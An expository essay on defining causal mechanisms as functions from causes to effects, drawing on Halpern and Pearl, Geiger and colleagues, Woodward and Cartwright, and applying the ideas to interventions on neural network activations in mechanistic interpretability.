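# Causal mechanisms as functions from causes to effects, and their role in mechanistic interpretability

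## Background: neural networks, variables and causes

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that examines the inside of neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. Its researchers say they are looking for mechanisms. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the field's name to the term "causal mechanism", which means roughly a lawlike function that turns the values of some variables (the causes) into the values of others (the effects). A list of things that tend to occur together inside a network does not describe a mechanism in this sense. Under the definition in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a mechanistic explanation must follow a continuous chain of causes up to the behaviour and yield predictions that a test could prove wrong.

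Interpretability research tries to understand what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does, whereas an ordinary test only records the model's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the branch that does this by studying the model's internal computations.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a calculation that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It does this through layers of small units, which researchers often call neurons. In the simplest kind of network, each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, for example one that turns every negative number into zero.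 The function's output is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the units in the next layer.

Suppose a unit receives two numbers and has the weights 2 and −1. If the incoming numbers are 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 2, and so is the activation. If another photograph produces the incoming numbers 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and the activation is zero. The weights are the same for both photographs because they are part of the network, while the activations are computed anew for each input. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs on many examples come close to what the designers wanted. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the network further.

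In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a neural network's weights to a compiled computer program and its activations to the memory the program works on. Each weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one. A reader who doesn't know what those activations stand for can't interpret the weight, just as an instruction to set y to x plus five is meaningless without knowing what x and y are. The comparison is imperfect in at least one way, because a programmer chose and named the program's variables, even if compiling removed the names, whereas nobody chose what a network's activations should stand for. As Barez and colleagues put it, designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

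This is also why good test results do not establish how a network computes its outputs. Two networks can give the same outputs on every test question while computing them very differently. One may rely on a pattern that holds generally and the other on a shortcut that happens to work on the test, and the difference may only appear on a kind of input that nobody tested.

### Inside a language model

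A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To produce a sentence or a chatbot's full answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then carries one vector for each position in the text through its layers. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Apart from a rescaling step that complicates the arithmetic a little, the stream at any layer equals the starting vectors plus everything that earlier components have added. A later component can cancel an earlier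 contribution only by adding its opposite. This additive structure makes transformers fairly convenient to study, because researchers can break the total down into what each component added.

One of the two main kinds of component is the attention head, which carries information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes how much that position and each earlier one should count. It then adds to the current position a transformed mixture of what the stream holds, drawn mainly from the positions that count most. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. These weights are easily confused with the attention pattern, which records how much each position counts. Training fixes the rule for computing the pattern, but the pattern itself varies from text to text, so it belongs with the activations.

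The other kind of component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is roughly the simple layered network described above, applied to each position separately. In Barez and colleagues' rough description, attention mostly moves and combines information across the text, while MLPs transform that information and often supply stored facts. At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

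Saphra and Wiegreffe give a small example of how the parts can work together. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" as the next token by combining attention heads, which researchers call induction heads. Some of them pick out an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. Nobody programmed the model to do this. The explanation is a proposal about what the trained weights do, and as with any such proposal, researchers can ask whether the network really works that way.

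### Variables, and what it takes for one to cause another

A variable is anything that can take different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses variables for whether a window breaks (1 if it does, 0 if it stays whole), a person's level of education on a six-step scale, and a person's income in dollars. In a language model, the token at the third position of the text is a variable, as are the activation of any unit and the probability that the network gives to "B". One can also treat a whole vector as a single variable with a very large number of possible values. Each weight in a trained network has just one value, so it is more natural to count it as part of the rule that leads from some variables to others.

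Two variables can vary together without either causing the other. For example, a storm often follows a fall in a barometer's reading, so someone who knew nothing about weather but kept careful records could predict storms quite well from the barometer. A drop in air pressure causes both the fall in the reading and the storm. Papineau (1978) states the difference in terms of what would have happened otherwise. In the same circumstances, rain would have followed the drop in pressure even if the barometer had not fallen, but not if the water vapour in the air had failed to condense. Condensation is part of the process by which the drop in pressure produces rain, and the barometer's fall is not.

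Records alone may not show whether a falling barometer causes storms, since the two go together either way. Moving the needle yourself can show that it doesn't. If you push it down by hand on a fine day, no storm comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to distinguish observing that a variable has a certain value from setting it to that value. A low reading you observe is a reason to expect a storm because it is evidence about the air pressure. If you set the reading yourself, it is no longer evidence about the pressure, so it doesn't help you predict a storm.

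The same thing can happen inside a network. For example, an earlier activation might be high whenever the text is in French, and two later activations might both depend on it. One of these might raise the probability of French words in the output, while the other has no effect on anything after it. Both would correlate equally well with French output, but the second, like the barometer, would have no effect on the outcome it correlates with.

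### Intervening

To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving the rest of the system to run as usual. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal models illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob controls the gas, the gas and the igniter control the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Suppose the knob is at high, so the meat would come out well done. If someone then fixes the flame at low by independent means, such as kerosene and a match, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays at high and the gas flows as before. Intervening on the flame changes the flame's effects but not its causes, so interventions reveal the direction of a causal relation as well as its existence.

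The change needs to be clean. Suppose an experimenter sets the barometer's needle by hand each morning to match the air pressure. The readings will still agree with the storms, even though the experimenter is moving the needle. Or suppose a doctor gives patients a pill that has no effect of its own, and they recover faster because being treated encourages them. The doctor has changed whether the patients take the pill, and they do recover faster as a result, but not because of the drug. Philosophers call a change "surgical" if it avoids such faults, so that anything that happens to the effect happens only through the variable that was set.

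This is hard to do with people and weather. Medical researchers can't both give a patient a pill and withhold it on the same morning. Instead, they compare groups and choose at random who gets the drug, which keeps factors like education or health insurance from influencing the choice. Even then, the result is an average over people who differ in many ways.

A neural network's activations are numbers in a computer's memory, so a researcher can read any of them exactly and replace it with any other number. Running the network again with the same weights and input gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. (The randomness in a chatbot's answers normally comes afterwards, when a program draws a token from the probabilities the network produces.) The researcher can therefore run the network once unchanged and once with a single activation changed, keeping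 everything before it identical. If the output differs, the change caused the difference on that input. Finding out whether it would have the same effect on other inputs requires more pairs of runs, but these take little computation.

Researchers in this field often contrast artificial neural networks with the brain. Neuroscientists can record from only some neurons at a time, with limited choice over which, and can present only a limited number of stimuli. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that in an artificial network it is not unusual to record every neuron's response to millions of stimuli, without any laboratory work. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) liken networks to the weather or an economy because all have a huge number of small variables that depend on one another in complicated ways. Unlike in those systems, researchers can measure and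 manipulate a network's small variables with perfect precision, so Geiger and colleagues think that claims about its structure can face the highest standard of experimental test.

This access requires having the network itself. Someone who can only send text to a company's model and read the replies can change the input but nothing inside the network, so such experiments are open mainly to the developers and to people who work with models whose weights are public.

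Geiger and colleagues remark that, in an obvious sense, everyone already knows the low-level causal facts about a network, because each activation follows from earlier activations and the weights by rules that anyone can look up. But a correct printout of the whole calculation behind a single predicted token would be almost no help to someone who wanted to know why the network predicted that token. That person needs a description with far fewer variables, and functions between them that a human can follow, that is still true of the network's calculation.

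## A causal mechanism as a function from causes to effects

Saphra and Wiegreffe define a causal mechanism as a lawlike function from causes to effects, each of which is a subset of the variables in a causal model. Philosophers have explained in several ways what makes such a function lawlike. The rest of the definition is fairly simple mathematics, although it is less specific than it seems.

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. It can describe a gas grill as well as a neural network, whose variables would be its inputs, activations and outputs. People also call a trained neural network a "model", but they are using the word in a different sense.

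A function gives exactly one result for every combination of values that the causes can take. Different combinations may give the same result, so we can't always infer the causes' values from the effect. Unlike a log of a network's past runs, the function also covers combinations that nobody has observed. Anyone who proposes a function therefore predicts the result for every input, and one new run can prove them wrong.

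Saphra and Wiegreffe define a causal mechanism over subsets of variables, so it can have several causes and several effects, with no limit on how far apart the causes and effects are. A network's whole calculation, from input to output, maps one subset of variables to another, so it literally meets the definition. So does the weighted sum inside a single unit. A stricter definition helps show how the large function relates to the small ones.

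### One function for each variable

Geiger and colleagues give a formal version in which every variable has exactly one mechanism. They begin with a signature, which is a set of variables and the range of values each can take. A total setting gives every variable one value from its range. The mechanism for each variable X is a function, F_X, that takes a total setting and returns a value for X. A causal model is a signature plus these functions. Geiger and colleagues leave out probability because a neural network's input fully determines its activations.

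In their small example, X can be any digit from 0 to 9 and Y is either true or false. F_Y returns true if X is above 5 and false otherwise, and F_X returns 0 for every setting.

F_Y takes the value of every variable as input, even Y itself, although only X affects the result. This lets us read the causal arrows off the functions instead of drawing them separately. A variable is a parent of Y if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, changing that variable alone changes the output of F_Y. X is a parent of Y because changing X from 5 to 6 changes Y from false to true, even though changing X from 1 to 2 has no effect.

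X has no parents in this example, so it is an input variable. Geiger and colleagues give each input variable a constant function and let the experimenter overwrite it with the input the model will run on. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, instead separate "exogenous" variables, whose values come from outside the model, from "endogenous" ones, and give functions only to the endogenous ones. The two approaches are equivalent for the purposes of this section.

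A solution of a model is a total setting in which every variable has the value that its own function returns. If the arrows never form a loop, there is exactly one solution, which can be found by computing each variable after its causes. A model with a loop can have no solution or more than one. Suppose X is 6 when Y is true and 0 when Y is false, and Y is true exactly when X is 5 or less. No setting satisfies both rules. If Y is instead true exactly when X is above 5, there are two solutions, and the model does not determine which one holds.

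Halpern and Pearl consider only models without loops. They argue that this excludes little, because one can give each event a time and let later variables depend on earlier ones. A chatbot takes its own previous words as input when generating text, but it can also be modeled without loops. Each position in the text has its own variables, and no activation depends on a later one.

### A network small enough to work by hand

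Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two units in the middle, h1 and h2, and one output, y. Let every variable range over all the real numbers. The mechanisms are:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

On the input (5, 2), the difference x1 − x2 is 3, so h1 is 3. The difference x2 − x1 is −3, which the unit turns into zero, so h2 is 0. The output y is their sum, 3. On the input (2, 5), h1 is 0 and h2 is 3, so y is again 3.

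Both inputs are parents of both h1 and h2, and both middle units are parents of y. The inputs are not parents of y. Once h1 and h2 are fixed, changing x1 does not change what F_y returns, so x1 can affect the output only through the middle units.

No input makes both middle units positive, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be above zero. So if the output unit returned the larger of h1 and h2 instead of their sum, no activation would change on any input. The mechanism would still be different, because if someone sets h1 to 3 and h2 to 4 by hand, the sum is 7 and the maximum is 4. F_y has a value for this combination even though no input produces it. Running the network without intervening on h1 and h2 therefore cannot show whether the output unit adds them or returns the larger one.

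### Putting mechanisms together

In the toy network, substituting the formulas for h1 and h2 into the formula for y gives y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), which is |x1 − x2|. None of the network's three functions computes this absolute difference on its own. This substitution, called composition, connects the formal definition to Saphra and Wiegreffe's. The formal model has one function per variable, and composing those functions gives a function from the subset {x1, x2} to the subset {y}. Similarly, pairing F_h1 with F_h2 gives a function from {x1, x2} to {h1, h2}.

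In general, we set the chosen causes to some values, let the remaining mechanisms compute everything else, and read off the chosen effects. In a model without loops, each setting of the causes gives only one result, so this procedure defines a function. But any input variable that isn't among the chosen causes must also be given a value.

This network has no single function from x1 alone to y, because the function depends on the value of x2. With x2 held at 2 it is |x1 − 2|, and with x2 held at 5 it is |x1 − 5|. Even the direction of the effect can differ. Raising x1 from 3 to 4 raises y from 1 to 2 when x2 is 2, but lowers y from 2 to 1 when x2 is 5. A description of the mechanism can either include x2 among the causes or state the value at which x2 is held, but the claim "x1 increases y" is incomplete on its own.

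Ordinary causal claims often leave out background conditions. Halpern and Pearl describe a model in which wood burns if someone lights a match and the wood is dry. The model has no variable for oxygen, so the presence of oxygen is built into the function. This is reasonable for most forest fires, but for fires on Mount Everest, they note, one might want to include oxygen as a variable, and its presence could then be a cause of the fire.

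A composed function also depends on the mechanisms along the way. Suppose a researcher holds h1 at a fixed value while the inputs vary. The mechanism for y is still h1 + h2, but the function from the inputs to y has changed:

| Input (x1, x2) | y normally | y with h1 held at 3 | y with h1 held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The function from inputs to output becomes 3 + max(0, x2 − x1) when h1 is held at 3, and max(0, x2 − x1) when h1 is held at 0. On the input (5, 2), h1 is already 3, so holding it there doesn't affect the output, and a researcher who tried only that input would not see that the function had changed.

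Halpern and Pearl describe each equation in a causal model as a distinct mechanism that an outside action can modify without altering the others. The three functions of the toy network fit this description, but the absolute difference does not, because changing it requires changing at least one of the three. In this sense the per-variable functions are more basic than the composed ones, although Saphra and Wiegreffe's definition covers both.

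Composition also loses information. Another network could compute the larger and the smaller of the two inputs in its middle units, then subtract the smaller from the larger. Its function from inputs to output would still be |x1 − x2|, but its middle units would have quite different mechanisms.

### Three ways of replacing a mechanism

Holding h1 at 3 is what Geiger and colleagues call a hard intervention. It replaces F_h1 with a constant function that returns 3 for every input. In this case, then, defining an intervention as a change to a variable is equivalent to defining it as a change to the function that sets the variable. The intervention also removes the arrows from x1 and x2 to h1, because a constant function doesn't depend on its inputs. Two standard experiments on networks, setting an activation to zero (ablation) and replacing it with its value on another input (activation patching),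 are hard interventions.

A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with another function, which need not be constant. For example, a researcher could remove the cut-off at zero from the first middle unit, so that h1 = x1 − x2. The arrows into h1 remain, since it still depends on x1 and x2. On (5, 2), the output is still 3. On (2, 5), h1 is now −3 and h2 is 3, so y is 0. The network now computes max(0, x1 − x2).

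Geiger and colleagues call their most general kind of change an interventional. It produces a new mechanism from the old one. For example, the interventional "double whatever h1's mechanism returns" makes h1 equal to 2 × max(0, x1 − x2), so the output on (5, 2) becomes 6. A soft intervention that replaces h1's mechanism with this formula gives the same model. Repeating the soft intervention has no further effect, because the second replacement overrides the first, but doubling twice gives four times the original value, and the output on (5, 2) becomes 12. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the effect of repetition with their digit example, where reversing the rule for Y twice restores the original model.

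Hard interventions are easier to reason about. If they target different variables, their order doesn't matter, and if they target the same variable, only the last one takes effect. Interventionals in general lack the second property, but they can preserve part of a variable's old value, while a hard intervention discards all of it. Suppose a variable holds a whole number and someone wants to set its tens digit to 0 and keep the other digits. Then 472 should become 402 and 835 should become 805. No constant can do this, so the new value has to depend on what the old mechanism would have returned.

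Researchers face a similar task when they want to change just one of several quantities that they suspect a network stores in the same group of activations. Geiger and colleagues prove that some well-behaved families of interventionals have the same structure as hard interventions on a different set of variables. In the whole-number example, those variables would be the separate digits.

### Direction

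A mechanism has a direction, which an algebraic equation lacks. The equation y = 2x is equivalent to x = y/2, but as a mechanism for y, the same formula means that y gets its value by doubling x. Halpern and Pearl compare the equal sign in such a formula to an assignment statement in a programming language, which computes the right side and stores the result under the name on the left.

Suppose a mechanism sets y to 2x, and x is 3, so y is 6. If someone sets x to 5, the mechanism still operates and y becomes 10. If someone instead sets y to 10 directly, x stays at 3, and the equation y = 2x no longer holds because the intervention removed the mechanism that made it true.

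In a rival model, y is the input and x gets its value by halving y. The two models agree whenever they run undisturbed, so no record of x and y from such runs could distinguish them. They differ only in what they imply about interventions. In the rival model, setting y to 10 makes x equal 5, and setting x has no effect on y.

A causal mechanism can have a direction without losing information. The toy network does lose information, because an output of 3 could come from (5, 2), (2, 5) or (10, 7). Doubling loses none, since anyone who knows y can work out x exactly, but it still has a direction. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a flagpole and its shadow. One can calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length and the position of the sun, yet people say that the height explains the shadow and would find it awkward to say the reverse.

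The direction of causation in a neural network is rarely in dispute, because the program computes earlier activations first and uses them to compute later ones. But researchers have to argue for the direction if they replace the network's many activations with a few variables of their own choosing, just as modellers of weather or illness do.

### What a mechanism does in general and what made the difference this time

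A mechanism is a general function, but someone who asks why a thing happened on a particular occasion usually wants to know which events made the difference. Philosophers call these events actual causes. Halpern and Pearl distinguish mechanisms from actual causes. In their account, a causal model contains general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can cause forest fires, and people use the model to work out whether arson caused a particular fire.

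Let a and b each be either 0 or 1, and let y = max(a, b), so that y is 1 if at least one of them is. Suppose both are 1. We know the mechanism, but what caused y to be 1? An obvious test is whether y would have been 0 if a had been 0. It would not, because b would still have been 1. The same goes for b, so by this test neither was a cause.

Halpern and Pearl's version has two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either match would have been enough to burn it down. Most people would hesitate to say that neither arsonist caused the fire. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, both did. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

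- The event and the outcome both occurred.
- There is some way of setting other variables, possibly contrary to fact, under which the outcome would have been absent had the event been different. With the event as it actually was, moving any of those other variables to that setting must leave the outcome in place, even if one also puts any of the variables on the path from the event to the outcome back to their actual values.
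- No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

If b were 0 instead of 1, y would be 1 when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0, so y would depend on a. With a at 1, changing b from 1 to 0 leaves y at 1. So a = 1 is an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is b = 1. The pair is not an actual cause, because each member is already one on its own.

The clause about restoring actual values is needed for cases where one potential cause takes effect before another can. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. If the model contains only the two throws and the shattering, the mechanism is again a maximum, and both throws count as causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each rock that represents whether it hits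 the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit.

In this larger model, only Suzy's throw passes the test for causing the shattering. The shattering depends on Billy's throw only if we suppose that Suzy did not throw. But if "Billy's rock hits" is then held at its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy threw. In both models, the shattering is the same function of the two throws, their maximum. Only the mechanisms in between differ, and that difference changes which throws count as causes.

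Different mechanisms can also have the same actual causes. If y is the minimum of a and b instead of the maximum, y is 1 only if both are, as when it takes two matches to burn the forest. With a = b = 1, changing either one turns y to 0, so each is an actual cause without any further supposition. The 2005 definition therefore gives the same list of causes here for the minimum as for the maximum. To tell the functions apart, one needs to know what y would be with a = 1 and b = 0. Similarly, a researcher who correctly listed every activation that caused a network's answer on one input might still not know how the network combines them.

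Halpern changed the definition in 2015. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses the later version, which allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. For the maximum, holding b at its actual value of 1 keeps y at 1 whatever a is, so a = 1 is no longer a cause by itself. Changing both a and b to 0 does change y, so the pair is now the cause. For the minimum, a = 1 and b = 1 are each still a cause by themselves. The later definition therefore distinguishes the two cases, but it changes only what counts as a cause, not the functions themselves.

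Strobel and colleagues apply this definition to the predictions of neural networks. In their running example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and scores of 0.5 or more count as high risk. A causal model describes how the applicant's features depend on one another. For instance, high expenses without a high income can lead to negative cash flow. Their program searches for every minimal set of features that was an actual cause of the rating. There was more than one such set in 68.7% of the cases in their experiments. In a case study on a US food assistance programme, ignoring the dependencies between features more than doubled the median number of causes reported, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model.

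This could help an applicant who wants to know which facts counted against them. But it explains little about how the network works, because the analysis represents the network as one function from five features to a score.

### Whether an explanation has to contain a mechanism

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that causal mechanisms are a necessary component of any causal model that explains an outcome, citing both parts of *Causes and Explanations*. This is true of causal models by definition, since a causal model is a set of variables with functions that relate them. If we had only the variables and their ranges, we couldn't work out what would happen if one of them changed.

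Requiring a function asks for more than a diagram of arrows, as the two arson cases show. The diagram has an arrow from each match to the fire whether one match is enough or both are needed. Halpern and Pearl point out that the cases differ only in the function for the fire. Someone who had only the arrows could not tell whether one match would start the fire.

But an explanation may leave out a mechanism that the model contains. In the second part of the paper, Halpern and Pearl define explanation relative to what a person already knows. Roughly, an explanation is a fact that the person isn't sure of and that, if true, would be a cause of the outcome in every situation they still consider possible. If one match is enough to start the fire, "the first arsonist did it" explains it. If the fire needs both matches and the person also considers lightning possible, only "both arsonists did it"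 explains it, since naming one would leave the person asking who the other was. So their definition of explanation distinguishes two cases that their definition of cause treats alike.

When the person may also be unsure how the world works, Halpern and Pearl let an explanation have two parts, some causal information and a particular fact. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer but doesn't know where he worked needs to be told about the job, and the explanation can leave out the causal model. For someone who already knows about the job, the explanation may consist of the connection between asbestos fibres and cancer. Saphra and Wiegreffe's sentence is therefore too strong if it is read as a claim about what an explanation must state.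 The first person gets a good explanation that doesn't mention a mechanism, although the job explains the illness only because the mechanism exists.

People who study neural networks are mostly in the second person's position. They know the input and the output, and they want to know how the two are connected. Halpern and Pearl's informal remarks suit this case well, but their formal definition seems not to. Even in its general form, it requires the particular fact to be one the person does not already know. Taken literally, this would rule out telling somebody how asbestos led to Mr Johansson's illness if the fact cited is his job and they already know what his job is.

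The problem is worse for a researcher who has a network's weights and its input. Only one situation is possible given what this researcher knows, so an explanation has no fact left to add, and by Halpern and Pearl's definition there is nothing to explain. Halpern and Pearl represent what a person knows as the set of situations the person has not ruled out, which in effect assumes that the person has already worked out everything that follows from what they know. A researcher with a billion weights has not done this, and still lacks a mechanism that is simple enough to follow and that the network really has.

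The formal definitions do not guarantee that second requirement, because any function of the right type can serve as F_X. For example, a model could have a function in which the barometer's reading determines whether a storm comes. That function would satisfy every definition above, but the model would give definite, wrong answers about what happens when somebody pushes the needle down by hand.

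## Laws, invariance and organised parts: what makes a function a mechanism

One objection to defining a causal mechanism as a function from causes to effects is that it makes mechanisms too easy to find. Suppose the toy network's two inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9. A table with 100 rows could list the output for every pair of inputs. The table is a function from causes to effects, and it correctly predicts what happens when someone sets the inputs by hand, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about how the network works. Treating the whole network as one large function has the same problem.

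The table correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the inputs, but it leaves out everything between the inputs and the output. This differs from the fault in a rule that predicts storms from barometer readings, which wrongly predicts the effects of interventions. Philosophers have proposed several further requirements for a mechanism, and a requirement that excludes the barometer rule may still allow the table.

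### Lawlike regularities

Saphra and Wiegreffe's definition already includes one such requirement, that the mechanism be "lawlike". They cite Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, who describes a causal mechanism as a sequence of events or conditions, governed by lawlike regularities, that leads from the cause to the outcome. For example, when the price of a good rises, people consume less of it. The mechanism is that individual consumers notice the higher price, work out what now suits them best and buy less.

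Little opposes the view, associated with David Hume, that causation consists only of regularities among observable things. He treats the regularity between price and consumption as a symptom of the mechanism, and the lawlike regularities in his definition govern the steps in between. His mechanism is therefore the chain of steps that connects a cause to its outcome, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe define a mechanism as a function from cause to outcome. A function can summarise the chain without describing any of its steps, so the 100-row table fits their definition but not his.

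"Lawlike" is also hard to define. In the post *Causal mechanisms*, Little gives nearly the same definition without the clause about regularities, and endorses the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's claim that causation can't be reduced to regularities. Social regularities have many exceptions. Little's example in *Woodward on mechanisms* (2011) is that people tend to contribute too little to a public good, since each can benefit from what the others contribute. This tendency can fail when people organise themselves, an organisation puts pressure on them, or their religion makes them generous. If "lawlike" meant "without exceptions", this example would not count as a mechanism.

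Philosophers usually reserve the word "law" for statements like Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which apply very widely and have few exceptions or none. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, points out that most mechanisms depend on relationships that apply less widely and have more exceptions. When a block slides down a ramp, the friction equals a constant times the force that presses the two surfaces together. The constant depends on the surfaces, so greasing the ramp changes it. A stretched spring pulls back in proportion to how far it has stretched, but only up to a limit. We still use both relationships to explain how things work.

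Requiring only a regularity would be too weak, because the correlation between a falling barometer and a storm would qualify. Requiring the regularity to support claims about what would happen in other cases does not exclude this correlation either. As Woodward notes, there is a natural sense in which a storm would be more likely if the barometer were falling.

In a neural network, even a regularity with no exceptions can fail to be causal. In the toy network, h2 is zero whenever h1 is positive, for every possible input. But h1 does not keep h2 at zero. On the input (2, 5), h2 is 3, and it stays at 3 if a researcher sets h1 to 4. The regularity holds only because the inputs determine both units and never make both positive.

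### Invariance under intervention

Woodward replaces the idea of a law with invariance. A relationship between X and Y is invariant if it continues to hold, at least approximately, under some interventions on X. The friction formula is invariant because it holds under many interventions on the force. If someone puts a weight on the block, the formula still gives the right friction. It might fail for an enormous weight, but Woodward doesn't require a relationship to hold under every intervention. The correlation between barometer readings and storms is not invariant, because it doesn't hold under any intervention on the barometer.

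*Mechanistic Explanation* (Woodward, 2013) adds that causal relationships can be more or less stable when background conditions change. Someone with more than forty repeats of a certain DNA sequence in the huntingtin gene will develop Huntington's disease in almost any environment and with almost any other genes. Many other links between genes and traits are much less stable. Other things being equal, people find explanations deeper when they use stable relationships. Such relationships are also more useful because they are more likely to hold in new situations.

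Little concludes that the social world has no intervention-invariant relationships, because social regularities are probabilistic and full of exceptions. This seems too strong. Woodward allows invariant relationships to have exceptions and narrow scope, and his later paper requires only that an intervention on a cause change the probability of the effect. A relationship between price and consumption meets this standard if raising the price usually reduces consumption in some range of circumstances.

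The activation-level functions inside a trained network meet the requirement trivially. As long as the weights stay fixed, the program computes y as h1 + h2 for every input and every value a researcher gives h1 or h2, so nobody has to discover how far the rule extends. Further training might change the rule, but like greasing the ramp, that doesn't count against the rule as it stands.

The requirement is more demanding when a researcher replaces these functions with a simpler summary. For example, they might say that the toy network subtracts x2 from x1. If they started from (5, 2) and raised x1 to 9, they would correctly predict an output of 7. But if they lowered x1 to 1, they would predict −1, and the network would return 1. The summary is invariant as long as x1 is at least as large as x2. Like the formula for a spring, it is useful if one knows where it stops working. The absolute difference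 is a better summary because it works for all inputs.

Descriptions of real networks are usually more like the subtraction rule. Suppose a researcher says that an attention head copies names. The head's arithmetic applies to every text, but the summary may not. The head might copy "Mary" but not "Will", which is also an ordinary word, or it might copy names in stories but do something different in computer code. The weights determine where the summary holds, but the researcher can't simply look up the range and has to find it by experiment. Without a stated range, it is unclear what would count as a counterexample.

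Invariance therefore deals with the barometer rule, but not with the 100-row table. The table is perfectly invariant under interventions on the inputs.

### Parts that can change separately

To exclude the table, one has to say something about parts. Woodward proposes four conditions that any acceptable model of a mechanism must meet:

- It describes an organised set of parts.
- A generalisation that is invariant under interventions describes how each part behaves.
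- It is possible to change each of these generalisations without changing the others.
- The model lets us work out how the overall result would vary if someone changed the inputs to the parts, or the parts themselves.

Woodward claims only that these conditions are necessary, not that they are sufficient. He calls the third modularity. The change has to be possible in principle, even if no one could make it in practice.

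The block on the ramp meets all four conditions. If g is the strength of gravity, φ the angle of the ramp and μ the friction constant, the block accelerates at g sin φ − μg cos φ. On a 30-degree ramp with g = 9.8 and μ = 0.2, that is about 3.2 metres per second squared. Greasing the ramp enough to halve μ changes the friction rule but not the gravity rule, and the acceleration rises to about 4.1. Moving the ramp somewhere with weaker gravity would change the gravity rule instead. It would also reduce the force between block and ramp, and therefore the friction, but friction would still be μ times that force. This is consistent with modularity, which requires the rules to be independent of one another but allows the values to depend on one another.

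A biological example shows what this adds to a table of inputs and outputs. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes when lactose is present. François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed that a repressor protein normally blocks the genes for these enzymes, and that a substance formed from lactose disables the repressor. In a rival model, lactose would switch the genes on directly. Both models give the same table for normal bacteria, with enzymes if there is lactose and none if there isn't. They differ about mutants that can't make the repressor. On the rival model, these mutants should still need lactose to make the enzymes. On Jacob and Monod's model, they should make the enzymes all the time, because losing the repressor doesn't change how the enzyme genes work, and the mutants do behave this way.

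The 100-row table fails Woodward's conditions because it describes no parts, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone changed one, for example by holding h1 at 3. The network's three separate functions meet the conditions. "Mechanism" is a relative term, however, because each function describes only how its unit's output depends on its input, and the unit could have its own mechanism that a finer description would reveal.

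### Cartwright's toaster

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues against the stronger claim, held by several philosophers, that every causal system is modular. The version she attacks requires each effect to have its own cause that can give it any of its possible values without influencing the other effects. She describes a toaster in which a lever moves forward when the toast is ready, pushing the rack open and breaking the electrical circuit. Bolts hold the rack to the lever, so nothing in a working toaster moves the rack alone, but the lever's movement clearly causes the rack's movement.

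Cartwright also thinks that universal modularity would have strange consequences. Apparently, nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused, or a device in a sealed vacuum that can't be opened without disturbing every part at once. Otherwise, we would have to say that one thing doesn't cause another inside the sealed device, even if it appears to.

An obvious answer is that someone could remove the bolts. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues more generally that what we call the cause is usually only part of the complete cause, which includes helpful conditions and the absence of disturbances. Even if the rack and the circuit share the lever as a cause, they probably don't share all of these other factors. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes it that kind of toaster, not a cause operating within it. She adds that disturbances often destroy the relation between cause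 and effect altogether, whereas modularity needs something that can adjust the effect.

This is a good reply to the claim that every effect has its own separate cause, but it is less effective against Woodward's third condition, which requires that the rule for the rack could change while the rule for the circuit stayed the same. Removing the bolts would change the first rule and leave the second alone. Cartwright recognises this other kind of modularity and mostly leaves it aside, though she sees no reason to assume that the necessary alternative arrangements are always possible. The sealed device is a harder case because, although Woodward can say that the other parts would carry on as before if someone could change one, it is less clear how anyone could find out.

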